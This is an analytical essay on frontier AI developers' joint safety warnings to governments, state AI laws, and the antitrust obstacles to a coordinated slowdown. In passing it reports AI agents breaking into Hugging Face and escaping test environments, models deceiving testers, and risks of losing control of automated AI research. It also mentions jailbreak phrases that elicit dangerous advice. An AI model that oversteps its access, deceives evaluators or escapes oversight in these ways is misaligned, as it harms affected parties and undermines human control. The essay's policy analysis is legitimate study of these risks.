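The thresholds in the state laws address much of this. California's SB 53 applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Suppose a processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million processor-hours and cost about $140 million. A start-up that can't afford this has no duties under the law. A start-up that trains such a model but earns less than $500 million a year must report on its new frontier models and on serious incidents, but doesn't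 have to publish a framework.

The burden relative to revenue is greatest for companies just above the revenue threshold. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on the audit. That would put a challenger at a disadvantage, though the expense is probably small compared with the cost of training its models. OpenAI has also asked for federal rules that cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups, which suggests that it is not trying to burden them.

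Size thresholds become less useful for safety as training methods improve. At the eight-month halving rate used earlier, a developer could in two years use an eighth as much computing to match a model that now takes 10^26 operations, and so fall well below the threshold. Rules based on what a model can do, which OpenAI says it wants, would cover that developer. But they could also impose the full cost of testing and audits on a small company, so legislators can't fully protect newcomers and also cover every dangerous model.

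There is better evidence that large developers influence what the laws require. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) describes OpenAI lobbying states to pass AI safety laws "that the industry can live with". Such laws can still add new requirements, such as Illinois' annual audits. But SB 1047's safety testing before release and New York's ban on deploying models with unreasonable risks did not become law, and those were the provisions most likely to delay a leading company's next model.

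## Joint warnings to government

Joining a warning commits a developer to much less than endorsing a bill does, because the developer only tells governments that a danger exists, without accepting a set of rules. Rival laboratories have found it fairly easy to warn together, though their leaders' willingness to sign seems to depend on the demands in the text.

### Three texts and their signatories

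In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, two co-founders of xAI and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' announcement, notes that executives from Google and Microsoft signed but none from Meta did. The statement is not addressed to anyone in particular and proposes no specific measure.

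The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for much more. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. The statement does not specify which governments would impose the ban or who would decide whether scientists agreed.

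The Superintelligence Statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* adds Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, once the country's most senior military officer. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urged the heads of the biggest AI companies (Musk, Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg) to add their names, so apparently none of them had done so by early 2026, and there is no sign that any has since.

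"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. A copy of the launch-day list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

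The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's signed. These figures come from a tally quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which used headcounts from LinkedIn. xAI was absent. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools for doing so.

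| | 2023 statement | 2025 statement | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' support | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed | Apparently no head of a leading developer signed | Amodei and over 1,100 other employees signed; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Addressee | None named | None named | The US government |
| Request | Treat the risk as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Support work on tools for pacing |
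| Effect on developers if granted | None directly | They would have to stop work aimed at superintelligence | None until someone used the tools |

The companies' leaders signed two of the three texts, but not the one that would have stopped their own projects. Three texts are too few to prove that this was the reason, and some executives may have disliked the organiser or the other signatories. But Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said that they would slow down if they could or wished for more time. One reply to the post urging them to sign suggests that the statement should say more visibly that any commitment applies only if the whole world coordinates. An executive could then sign it without seeming to promise to stop alone.

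### Warnings in person and in a paper

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also addressed the G7 leaders at a working lunch in the French Alps in June 2026. According to *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*, they argued for collaboration and regulation but disagreed sharply about what those should mean.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, at a meeting convened by France. Amodei said that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, and Altman that "we could lose control of the future" to it. Both wanted governments to set safeguards. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that Amodei made four fairly specific requests:

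- a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments;
- common tests for misuse and loss of control;
- a system for notifying other countries of serious AI incidents.

Altman focused more on who should decide. He said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", but also warned against "doomerism", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026).

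Two other speakers complicated the message. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said his company had used a Chinese AI model to respond to OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. He concluded that the world needed open-source AI more than ever. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him calling the race "the product of choices" by the companies. Altman partly agreed, since he told the same meeting that companies had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again.

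Five days later, 22 researchers published a longer warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. An intelligence explosion would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more. These systems would help build better successors, which could speed up research again.

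InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek account of the paper, describes three dangers. New capabilities might arrive faster than society can adapt, for example by making pandemics or attacks on infrastructure easier to cause. People might lose control of the automated research, or a small lead might become a decisive advantage for one company or state. The paper also gives reasons an intelligence explosion might not happen: hardware could run short, some research tasks could resist automation, and each further discovery could take more work than the last.

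Their requests are the most detailed in these warnings. They want inspectors inside the companies and mandatory reports on how much research AI systems do, how fast capabilities improve, and how companies divide their research spending and use AI in high-stakes research decisions. They also propose safety requirements, the power to stop dangerous experiments, and limits on the rate of progress. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, adds that they want contingency plans for labour-market shocks and conflict between states. The industry authors signed in a personal capacity, so the paper does not bind their employers.

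### How a warning could change what governments do

Officials cannot easily judge a danger that exists mainly inside private companies. If one developer warns them, its rivals can reply that it is exaggerating or wants rules that suit its own products. A joint warning makes that reply harder.

Suppose an official thinks automated research has a 10 per cent chance of becoming dangerous within two years. She expects a well-informed developer to sign a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real, and 30 per cent of the time if it is not, since warnings can also be good publicity. One signature should raise her estimate to 25 per cent, and a second developer's signature to 50 per cent. If a third developer then refuses to sign, her estimate should fall to 12.5 per cent, close to the original 10 per cent.

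This calculation assumes that each developer decides independently. If the second signs only because the first did, an official learns nothing new from the second signature. Repeated warnings from the same people are not independent either. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 and 2025 statements and co-wrote the 2026 paper, so she should not count them three times. She also still hears from dissenters such as Zuckerberg, who rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, although Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter.

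A warning can also inform the signatories about each other. Suppose that most researchers at two laboratories would like the option to slow down, but each thinks that few others would. A confidential survey could correct their managers' beliefs but not their own, whereas a public list of signatures could correct both. The statements of 2023 and 2025 both say that they aim to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, commented on the July letter that this is "when coordination becomes possible". In the second version of the two-lab example, Lab A adopted a costly safeguard once it was two-thirds confident that Lab B would too. Signatures from Lab B's leaders could supply some of that confidence. Signatures from its staff supply less, because staff do not set company policy. Anonymous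 signatures, almost a quarter of the launch-day total, show colleagues how many people agree but not which ones.

A politician who wants to restrict a profitable industry can cite the industry's own leaders. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, did so at the UN Security Council, saying that the executives were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them" and adding, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) also reports his promise that Britain would make controlling AI central to the G20's work when it leads the group in 2027. The warning may have made this easier to say, but it probably did not change his mind, because Britain had been organising international work on AI safety since 2023.

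### What governments did afterwards

The best evidence that a warning worked would be an official who opposed a measure, changed position and cited the warning as the reason. There is no clear case of this. The next best evidence is a measure that fulfills the request in the warning and that nobody was working on beforehand.

Governments took several steps on AI in the months after the 2023 statement, but the statement may not have caused them. The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July, the White House announced its voluntary commitments that month, and Britain hosted the Bletchley Park summit in November. But the White House had already met the heads of several AI companies in early May, and the British prime minister had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the statement appeared. ChatGPT's success could explain both the statement and the government activity.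 The subjects governments discussed also only partly matched the statement's. The United Nations' summary of the July meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, includes hate speech and disinformation in its headline. Bletchley was a closer match, because the governments there agreed that frontier AI could cause "catastrophic" harm.

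No government has adopted the prohibition that the 2025 statement asked for. Within two months of the statement, Trump issued his order against state AI laws, and New York dropped its proposed ban on deploying unreasonably risky models.

"Pacing the Frontier" came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so any official who acted in August or September might have been reacting to the break-in. The strongest federal interventions of the summer came before the letter. The administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June and also forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. It acted because of what the models could do.

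The state legislators who called for a pacing framework in September went further than the letter. They called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Employees had asked the government for help because their companies could not slow down alone, but the legislators told the companies to start by themselves.

The US government rejected international control of AI. The day before the Security Council briefing, Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause". Trump has a financial interest in the question. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* reports that his financial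 disclosures show millions of dollars in purchases of technology shares, including Nvidia's.

Two later events are weak evidence that the warnings worked. The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents within days of Amodei's request for a notification system, but the US treasury secretary had described talks about the channel before the briefing. Trump signed the Accord one day after the intelligence explosion paper came out, too soon for the paper to have shaped it. Lori Trahan's November plans for the FRONTIER Act came closest to the paper's requests, with audits and disclosure of AI systems that help build their successors. The paper may have influenced her, but Anthropic had been warning about the same problem since June.

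### What there is to verify

Signatures are easy to verify. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the organisers confirmed each signature in 2023 by email or personal contact. But readers of "Pacing the Frontier" have to trust whoever checked the 267 anonymous signatures on its launch-day list.

It is much harder to check whether a signatory is sincere. A company could warn of an imminent danger in public and tell ministers in private that regulation can wait. Outsiders would not know unless the government published minutes of the meeting. Lobbying reports would not show the contradiction, because they omit the company's position.

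The company's conduct is more visible but easy to misread. At the UN, Altman said beating competitors was "not a reason to make rash decisions". OpenAI had recently released its Astra model even though outside testers could not determine whether it was safe. But it had also halted some of its work over the summer, and it announced a wider pause within days of the briefing. This record could be cited as proof of either hypocrisy or good faith. Even a company that builds as fast as it can may be sincere if it believes its rivals would continue without it.

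Actions that would take away little of a developer's lead are therefore a better test of whether it believes its own warning. Examples are publishing the share of research that AI systems do and handing over records that a regulator asks for. A developer that believes its warning has no good reason to refuse, and competition is a poor excuse for refusing or for paying for campaigns against legislators who propose such rules.

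### Making a warning testable

A warning is testable if it contains a named risk, a requested act, a date and a statement of what the signatories will do in the meantime. The 2023 statement names the risk of extinction, but almost any government could claim to treat that risk as a priority. The 2025 statement requests a definite act but gives no date. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the government to "support" an international effort, but either a treaty or a small research grant would count as support. None of the three says what the signatories will do in the meantime.

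Amodei said in his speech that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each system it releases safe, but Anthropic decides what is necessary, so nobody else can show that it has failed to do so. The September paper calls for oversight to be in place before an intelligence explosion begins. This is a sensible deadline, but nobody will know the date in advance.

In a more testable letter to Congress, the heads of three developers might say that they expect AI systems to carry out at least half of their companies' research, with only high-level supervision, by 30 June 2027, and that they doubt their staff could then detect a sabotaged experiment. They would ask Congress to require quarterly reports on automation by 31 March. Until then, each company would commit to publishing its own figure every quarter and not letting a model approve changes to the training of its successor.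 If the share were 30 per cent in June, officials would know that the signatories had been too alarmed, whereas if it were 60 per cent, the next warning would deserve more attention. Anyone could also see whether a company had stopped publishing its figure.

The three companies would need to measure the same thing. According to GovAI's summary of the September paper, Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent covers work that its systems completed with only high-level supervision. OpenAI instead said that its systems routinely did tasks that would take its employees days. Even if both statements are accurate, a reader can't tell from them which company had automated more.

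Each added detail also gives somebody a reason not to sign. thezvi argues that the July letter said about as much as it could without losing important signatories. Developers could sign a short common text and attach separate pledges, so that a disagreement over dates would not stop them from agreeing on the risk. Other organisations can supply the detail. Within two weeks of the letter, the think tank IFP published 23 policy ideas on automated AI research, which *Import AI 468* summarised (Clark, 2026). But the letter's signatories can still oppose any of these ideas that they have not endorsed.

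### Do warnings do any good?

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the July letter is still too soft. It says that society may need time to "address emerging risks". He suspects that readers will take those risks to mean agents breaking out of test environments, while many signatories mean AI that could replace humanity. thezvi replies that the ambiguity is deliberate and let people with different fears support the same request.

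The wording is broad enough that people with different views signed it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path he can see without a slowdown negotiated in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google worries that pacing could do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than improvise in a crisis. They agree on preparation but might well disagree about when to first act on those preparations. The vague text therefore binds nobody, and a government should not treat it as evidence that companies will accept a particular limit. It can still help hold them to account, because an executive who has signed a warning about the risk of extinction will find it awkward to tell a legislature later that the risk is imaginary.

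It is hard to rule out that the warnings are marketing when the signatories sell the product and calling for government tools doesn't reduce their earnings this quarter. Anonymous signatures are some evidence against this, because those signatories get no personal publicity, though many of them may own shares in their employer. Bengio and Hinton, who don't run AI companies, have given similar warnings, which makes the warning more credible but doesn't show why any particular executive joined it. A self-interested warning can still be true, so an official can ask for the internal test results behind it without first settling the question of motive.

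The most worrying objection is that warnings could speed up a race between states. A government that hears that AI may soon give one country a decisive advantage might try to gain that advantage first, and the September paper says that the mere prospect of such an advantage could provoke an international conflict. But the warnings also cover the risk that the winner would lose control, which makes winning less attractive.

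Suppose a government values winning at 100 if it keeps control and at −400 if it loses control, and thinks that the winner has a 5 per cent chance of losing control. The expected value of winning is then 75. If a warning convinces the government that winning with control is worth 200 and that the chance of losing control is 30 per cent, the expected value falls to 20. If the government accepts the figure of 200 but raises its estimate of the danger only to 10 per cent, the expected value rises to 140. Trump's speech to the General Assembly sounded like this last case. He said that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that America was leading China "by a lot". The briefing did not cause this, since he had wanted to win the race long before September, but it did not visibly change his estimate of the danger either.

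Developers can reduce this risk by publishing evidence of failed control alongside their capability forecasts, and by giving that evidence to rival governments at the same time. The UN Security Council is a good place to do that because the United States and China are both members. A private briefing to one government about how far ahead its companies are would be more likely to encourage a race.

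## Antitrust law and the request for a waiver

Developers run little legal risk by warning a government together, but they may break US antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The reasoning is that companies improve their products for fear of losing customers to rivals, and an agreement to ease off removes that fear. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing since the 1950s not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. An agreement to hold back AI models might have a much better motive, but it would take a similar form.

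### How courts judge an agreement between rivals

Courts use two main standards. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), without considering justifications. Under the "rule of reason", they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. Felstead (2025) says in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts decide most antitrust cases this way. The choice of standard matters for a joint pause because, under the per se rule, the developers could not argue in their defence that they had prevented a disaster.

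They might lose that argument under the rule of reason too. An engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. Courts have also declined to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, and to industries that need some joint rules to offer a product at all, such as college sports.

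The Justice Department and the FTC can both enforce Section 1, though only the department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins receives three times the proven loss. Suppose a pause reduced the value of a chatbot subscription by $2 a month for 20 million people over six months. The loss would be $240 million and the damages $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

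This changes the worked example of the two labs, where each lab got 8 if both adopted the safeguard and 4 if neither did. If a court ruling against their agreement would lower each lab's payoff by 20, a one-in-five chance of that ruling cancels the entire gain of 4 from cooperating.

### Threat reports and common safety tests

If a developer finds a phrase that makes chatbots give dangerous advice, it can usually share the phrase with its rivals without much antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, their statement focuses on technical information, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and not on prices, output or strategic plans. A developer could therefore explain how an attack works, but adding that the attack would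 delay its next model until March would reveal commercially sensitive information.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. The Act was set to last ten years. It lapsed in October 2025 and Congress then revived it with a short extension, so a company relying on it should check that it is still in force. Neither the statement nor the Act clearly covers information about a model that deceives its testers or helps someone design a pathogen.

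Courts would probably judge common safety tests under the rule of reason, and Felstead thinks most joint testing would survive. But competitors can use a standard to exclude a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court let a plastic manufacturer's antitrust claim against them succeed. Aidan Gomez's worry about who writes the rules could therefore lead to a lawsuit if a standards body shuts out developers such as Cohere.

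What the companies agree to do with the results also matters. If they agree only on how to measure a model's hacking skill, each can decide whether to release its model, but if they agree that nobody will release a model that scores above 50, they are restricting output.

### Release dates and training pace

Felstead applied antitrust law to Alaga and Schuett's four versions of a coordinated pause. A developer that pauses on its own, even under public pressure, has made no agreement, so it raises little concern. A contract to pause runs a considerable risk of being condemned as per se illegal. A shared auditor is easier to defend, although one developer's failed test would still stop another's work. If a law requires the pause, the developers are obeying it rather than conspiring.

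Courts have disagreed over a comparable use of a go-between. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two cases in which hotels allegedly used the same pricing software to coordinate their room rates. In 2025 the federal appeals court whose region includes California rejected a claim about hotels in Las Vegas. In July 2026 another federal appeals court revived a similar claim against casino hotels in Atlantic City, which had allegedly fed private data into the software.

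Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and consequences for cheating, would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A vague promise is safer in court, but its vagueness also keeps outsiders from checking it. Companies can avoid part of this problem by each admitting inspectors independently. Holland & Knight note that embedded evaluators do not require competitors to coordinate.

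Conditional commitments carry more antitrust risk than they appear to, because one company's statement that "we will pause if our rivals do" is also an offer that rivals can accept. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors that had all received the same letter proposing terms and then acted on it. An offer can cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to describe how it and its only rival could end a price war.

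A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 makes this kind of argument against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). Four paying users of the companies' chatbots filed it in a federal court in California on behalf of other subscribers, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs say that Amodei proposed a slowdown in his essay of 12 September and that the heads of the other three companies agreed the same day. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

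Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no internal documents. It says the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they needed one. That could discourage other companies from asking whether their plans are legal.

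The case has at least two weaknesses. Executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct alone cannot support a conspiracy claim. The subscribers must also show a loss. According to Legal 500, a judge in the same district recently dismissed a claim that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers offered no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Google and Anthropic both released new models in the two months after this suit was filed, which makes a loss harder to prove.

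### Asking the government together

Competitors have much more freedom to lobby together. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects joint efforts to persuade the government even when the companies hope to harm their rivals. In the 1961 case, railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. In the 1965 case, a union and large coal companies had lobbied the labour secretary for a minimum wage that small mines would struggle to pay. So even if David Sacks is right that Amodei wants rules that start-ups cannot afford, antitrust law doesn't stop Anthropic and OpenAI from asking for them together.

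The protection has limits:

- It does not cover a sham, in which a company uses the government process itself as a weapon. An example is filing baseless objections to a rival's permit just to delay it.
- It does not cover a private agreement that competitors use to put pressure on the government. In 1990 the Supreme Court condemned lawyers in Washington, DC, who had together refused to take poor defendants' cases until the city raised their fees.
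- It does not always cover private standards, even those that governments routinely adopt. The steel conduit makers argued that they were indirectly trying to influence legislation, and lost.

Developers may therefore jointly ask Congress for a 60-day wait before they use a new model in research, but they cannot safely agree to withhold their models until Congress acts or to observe the wait in the meantime.

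A protected petition can also be evidence about an unprotected agreement. In their September complaint, the plaintiffs date the alleged coordination to "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter asking the US government for help, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They nevertheless say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

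### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote in September that the government should mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them. To enable the talks, the government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". How narrow the waiver is depends on whether the conversations could end in an agreement about pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

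OpenAI disagreed that a waiver was needed. On 14 September Altman said his company did not have to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks, and that he saw no need for a waiver to discuss it. Lehane is probably right if the companies were comparing tests or threats. But his answer does not cover an agreement to limit training, and Amodei's plan would need much more legal help for that.

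FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express. He thinks the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let existing companies stop competing, a combination he called "moat-digging". His predecessor Lina Khan, a Democrat, also saw no need for special treatment, arguing that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products.

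The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division, thought current law could allow cooperation on safety, but said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". He pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

By early December 2026 the companies had neither a waiver nor an exemption, and the department had apparently not issued the guidance. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei put more weight on legislation. The same day, according to Ya Libnan, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with laboratories required to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The companies would have no antitrust problem if a law set those limits, but setting them privately would mean agreeing to restrict their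 own products.

### What companies can use now

| Route | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of one proposed arrangement | The department can change its mind, and others can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment for joint research and testing, and a way to avoid triple damages | Most agreements on pace or release |
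| Agency guidance | A general account of what enforcers are likely to challenge | Courts need not follow it |
| New legislation | An exemption from antitrust law, or a duty to pause | Congress has passed neither |

A company requests a business review letter by describing its plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that fear of the last answer may be one reason no frontier laboratory had requested a letter by 2025, since the company would have shown investigators its plan without learning whether the department would sue. Companies can ask the FTC for a similar advisory opinion.

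The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects companies that contract to do research or testing together. A court must apply the rule of reason to their joint venture. If they notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, they owe a successful plaintiff only its actual losses. In the example of the $2 subscriptions, this would reduce the damages from $720 million to $240 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of members' products, and most that restrict their research outside the venture. A joint project to design hacking tests would probably qualify, while a promise to stop training would not.

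The Act also covers standards organisations that have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would probably not qualify with only three companies in it. Even if it did, the protection would apply to the organisation, not to the companies that take part in it.

In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Under those guidelines, they did not normally challenge a collaboration if the companies' combined market share was 20 per cent or less, or, for joint research, if at least three independent efforts could replace theirs. The leading AI developers would struggle to meet either test. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents have asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

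### Why an official's promise may not hold

A business review letter states what the Justice Department intends at the time. A federal court has ruled that a present intention not to act does not confer future immunity, so a new head of the antitrust division could bring a case that a predecessor declined. The division's previous head left in February 2026, and Trump nominated Adam Candeub to the post in July.

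Informal approval gives companies even less protection. In the 1930s, oil companies that bought surplus petrol to support prices said that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorized those officials to grant it. Trump's signature on the Accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates.

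Federal officials also cannot stop others from suing. A court may find the agencies' guidance persuasive, but a subscriber who thinks a pause cost her money can still sue, generally within four years of the injury. If the pause happened in December 2026, she could sue in 2030, after the next president has taken office. State attorneys general can enforce both federal antitrust law and their own states' laws. Foley & Lardner's *Why State AGs Belong On Every Antitrust Risk Checklist* (2026) reports that Democrats took five of these offices from Republicans in November, and that 13 states will have a new attorney general in January. Several of the new attorneys general campaigned on stronger antitrust enforcement.

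Only Congress can remove all these risks, though Felstead notes that the Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Tom's Hardware quotes Trump calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", so he seems unlikely to use the act for a slowdown.

### Felstead's reforms and the case against an exemption

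Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants Congress to amend the 1993 Act to permit pauses that respond to a specific danger. The companies would have to agree on such a pause through a transparent process, set a time limit and provide a way to review it. He also supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would copy the 2015 cybersecurity exemption and apply it to information about risks from frontier models. He wants the agencies to publish new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, and the Justice Department to encourage laboratories to request business reviews.

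He concedes that most cooperation on safety may already be legal, but argues that the fear of a long lawsuit is enough to deter it, whoever would win. This is plausible for a cautious legal department, but the laboratories' own record is mixed. Without an exemption, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's members share information about threats.

Opponents of an exemption emphasize such examples. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, says that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

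The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust specialists in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted, given the engineers' case, that the agencies could lawfully trade competition for safety.

Kanter's point is convincing for threat reports and common tests, but the law probably does prohibit developers from binding each other to a slower pace. An exemption would let the companies decide when to slow down, for how long and who has to join, and they have an obvious interest in those decisions. A law requiring every developer to wait would leave the decisions to elected officials. Felstead himself calls a legal duty to pause the cleanest solution, though he thinks it is the least likely in the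 near term. Until Congress imposes one, his narrow amendment would at least give developers a lawful way to respond together to a sudden danger.

### How European law differs

The European Union's main rule on agreements between competitors, Article 101 of its founding treaty, expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development" or production. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

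Unlike American law, European law lets companies defend any agreement that restricts competition by showing that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A joint pause could fail the last condition if every leading developer took part. The EU also exempts some joint research automatically, but not agreements that limit output or stop the partners from doing unrelated research on their own. Private plaintiffs can sue in national courts, where they generally recover their actual loss rather than three times that amount. An American waiver would not affect these rules, so companies that sell in both markets would need a separate answer from the European Commission.
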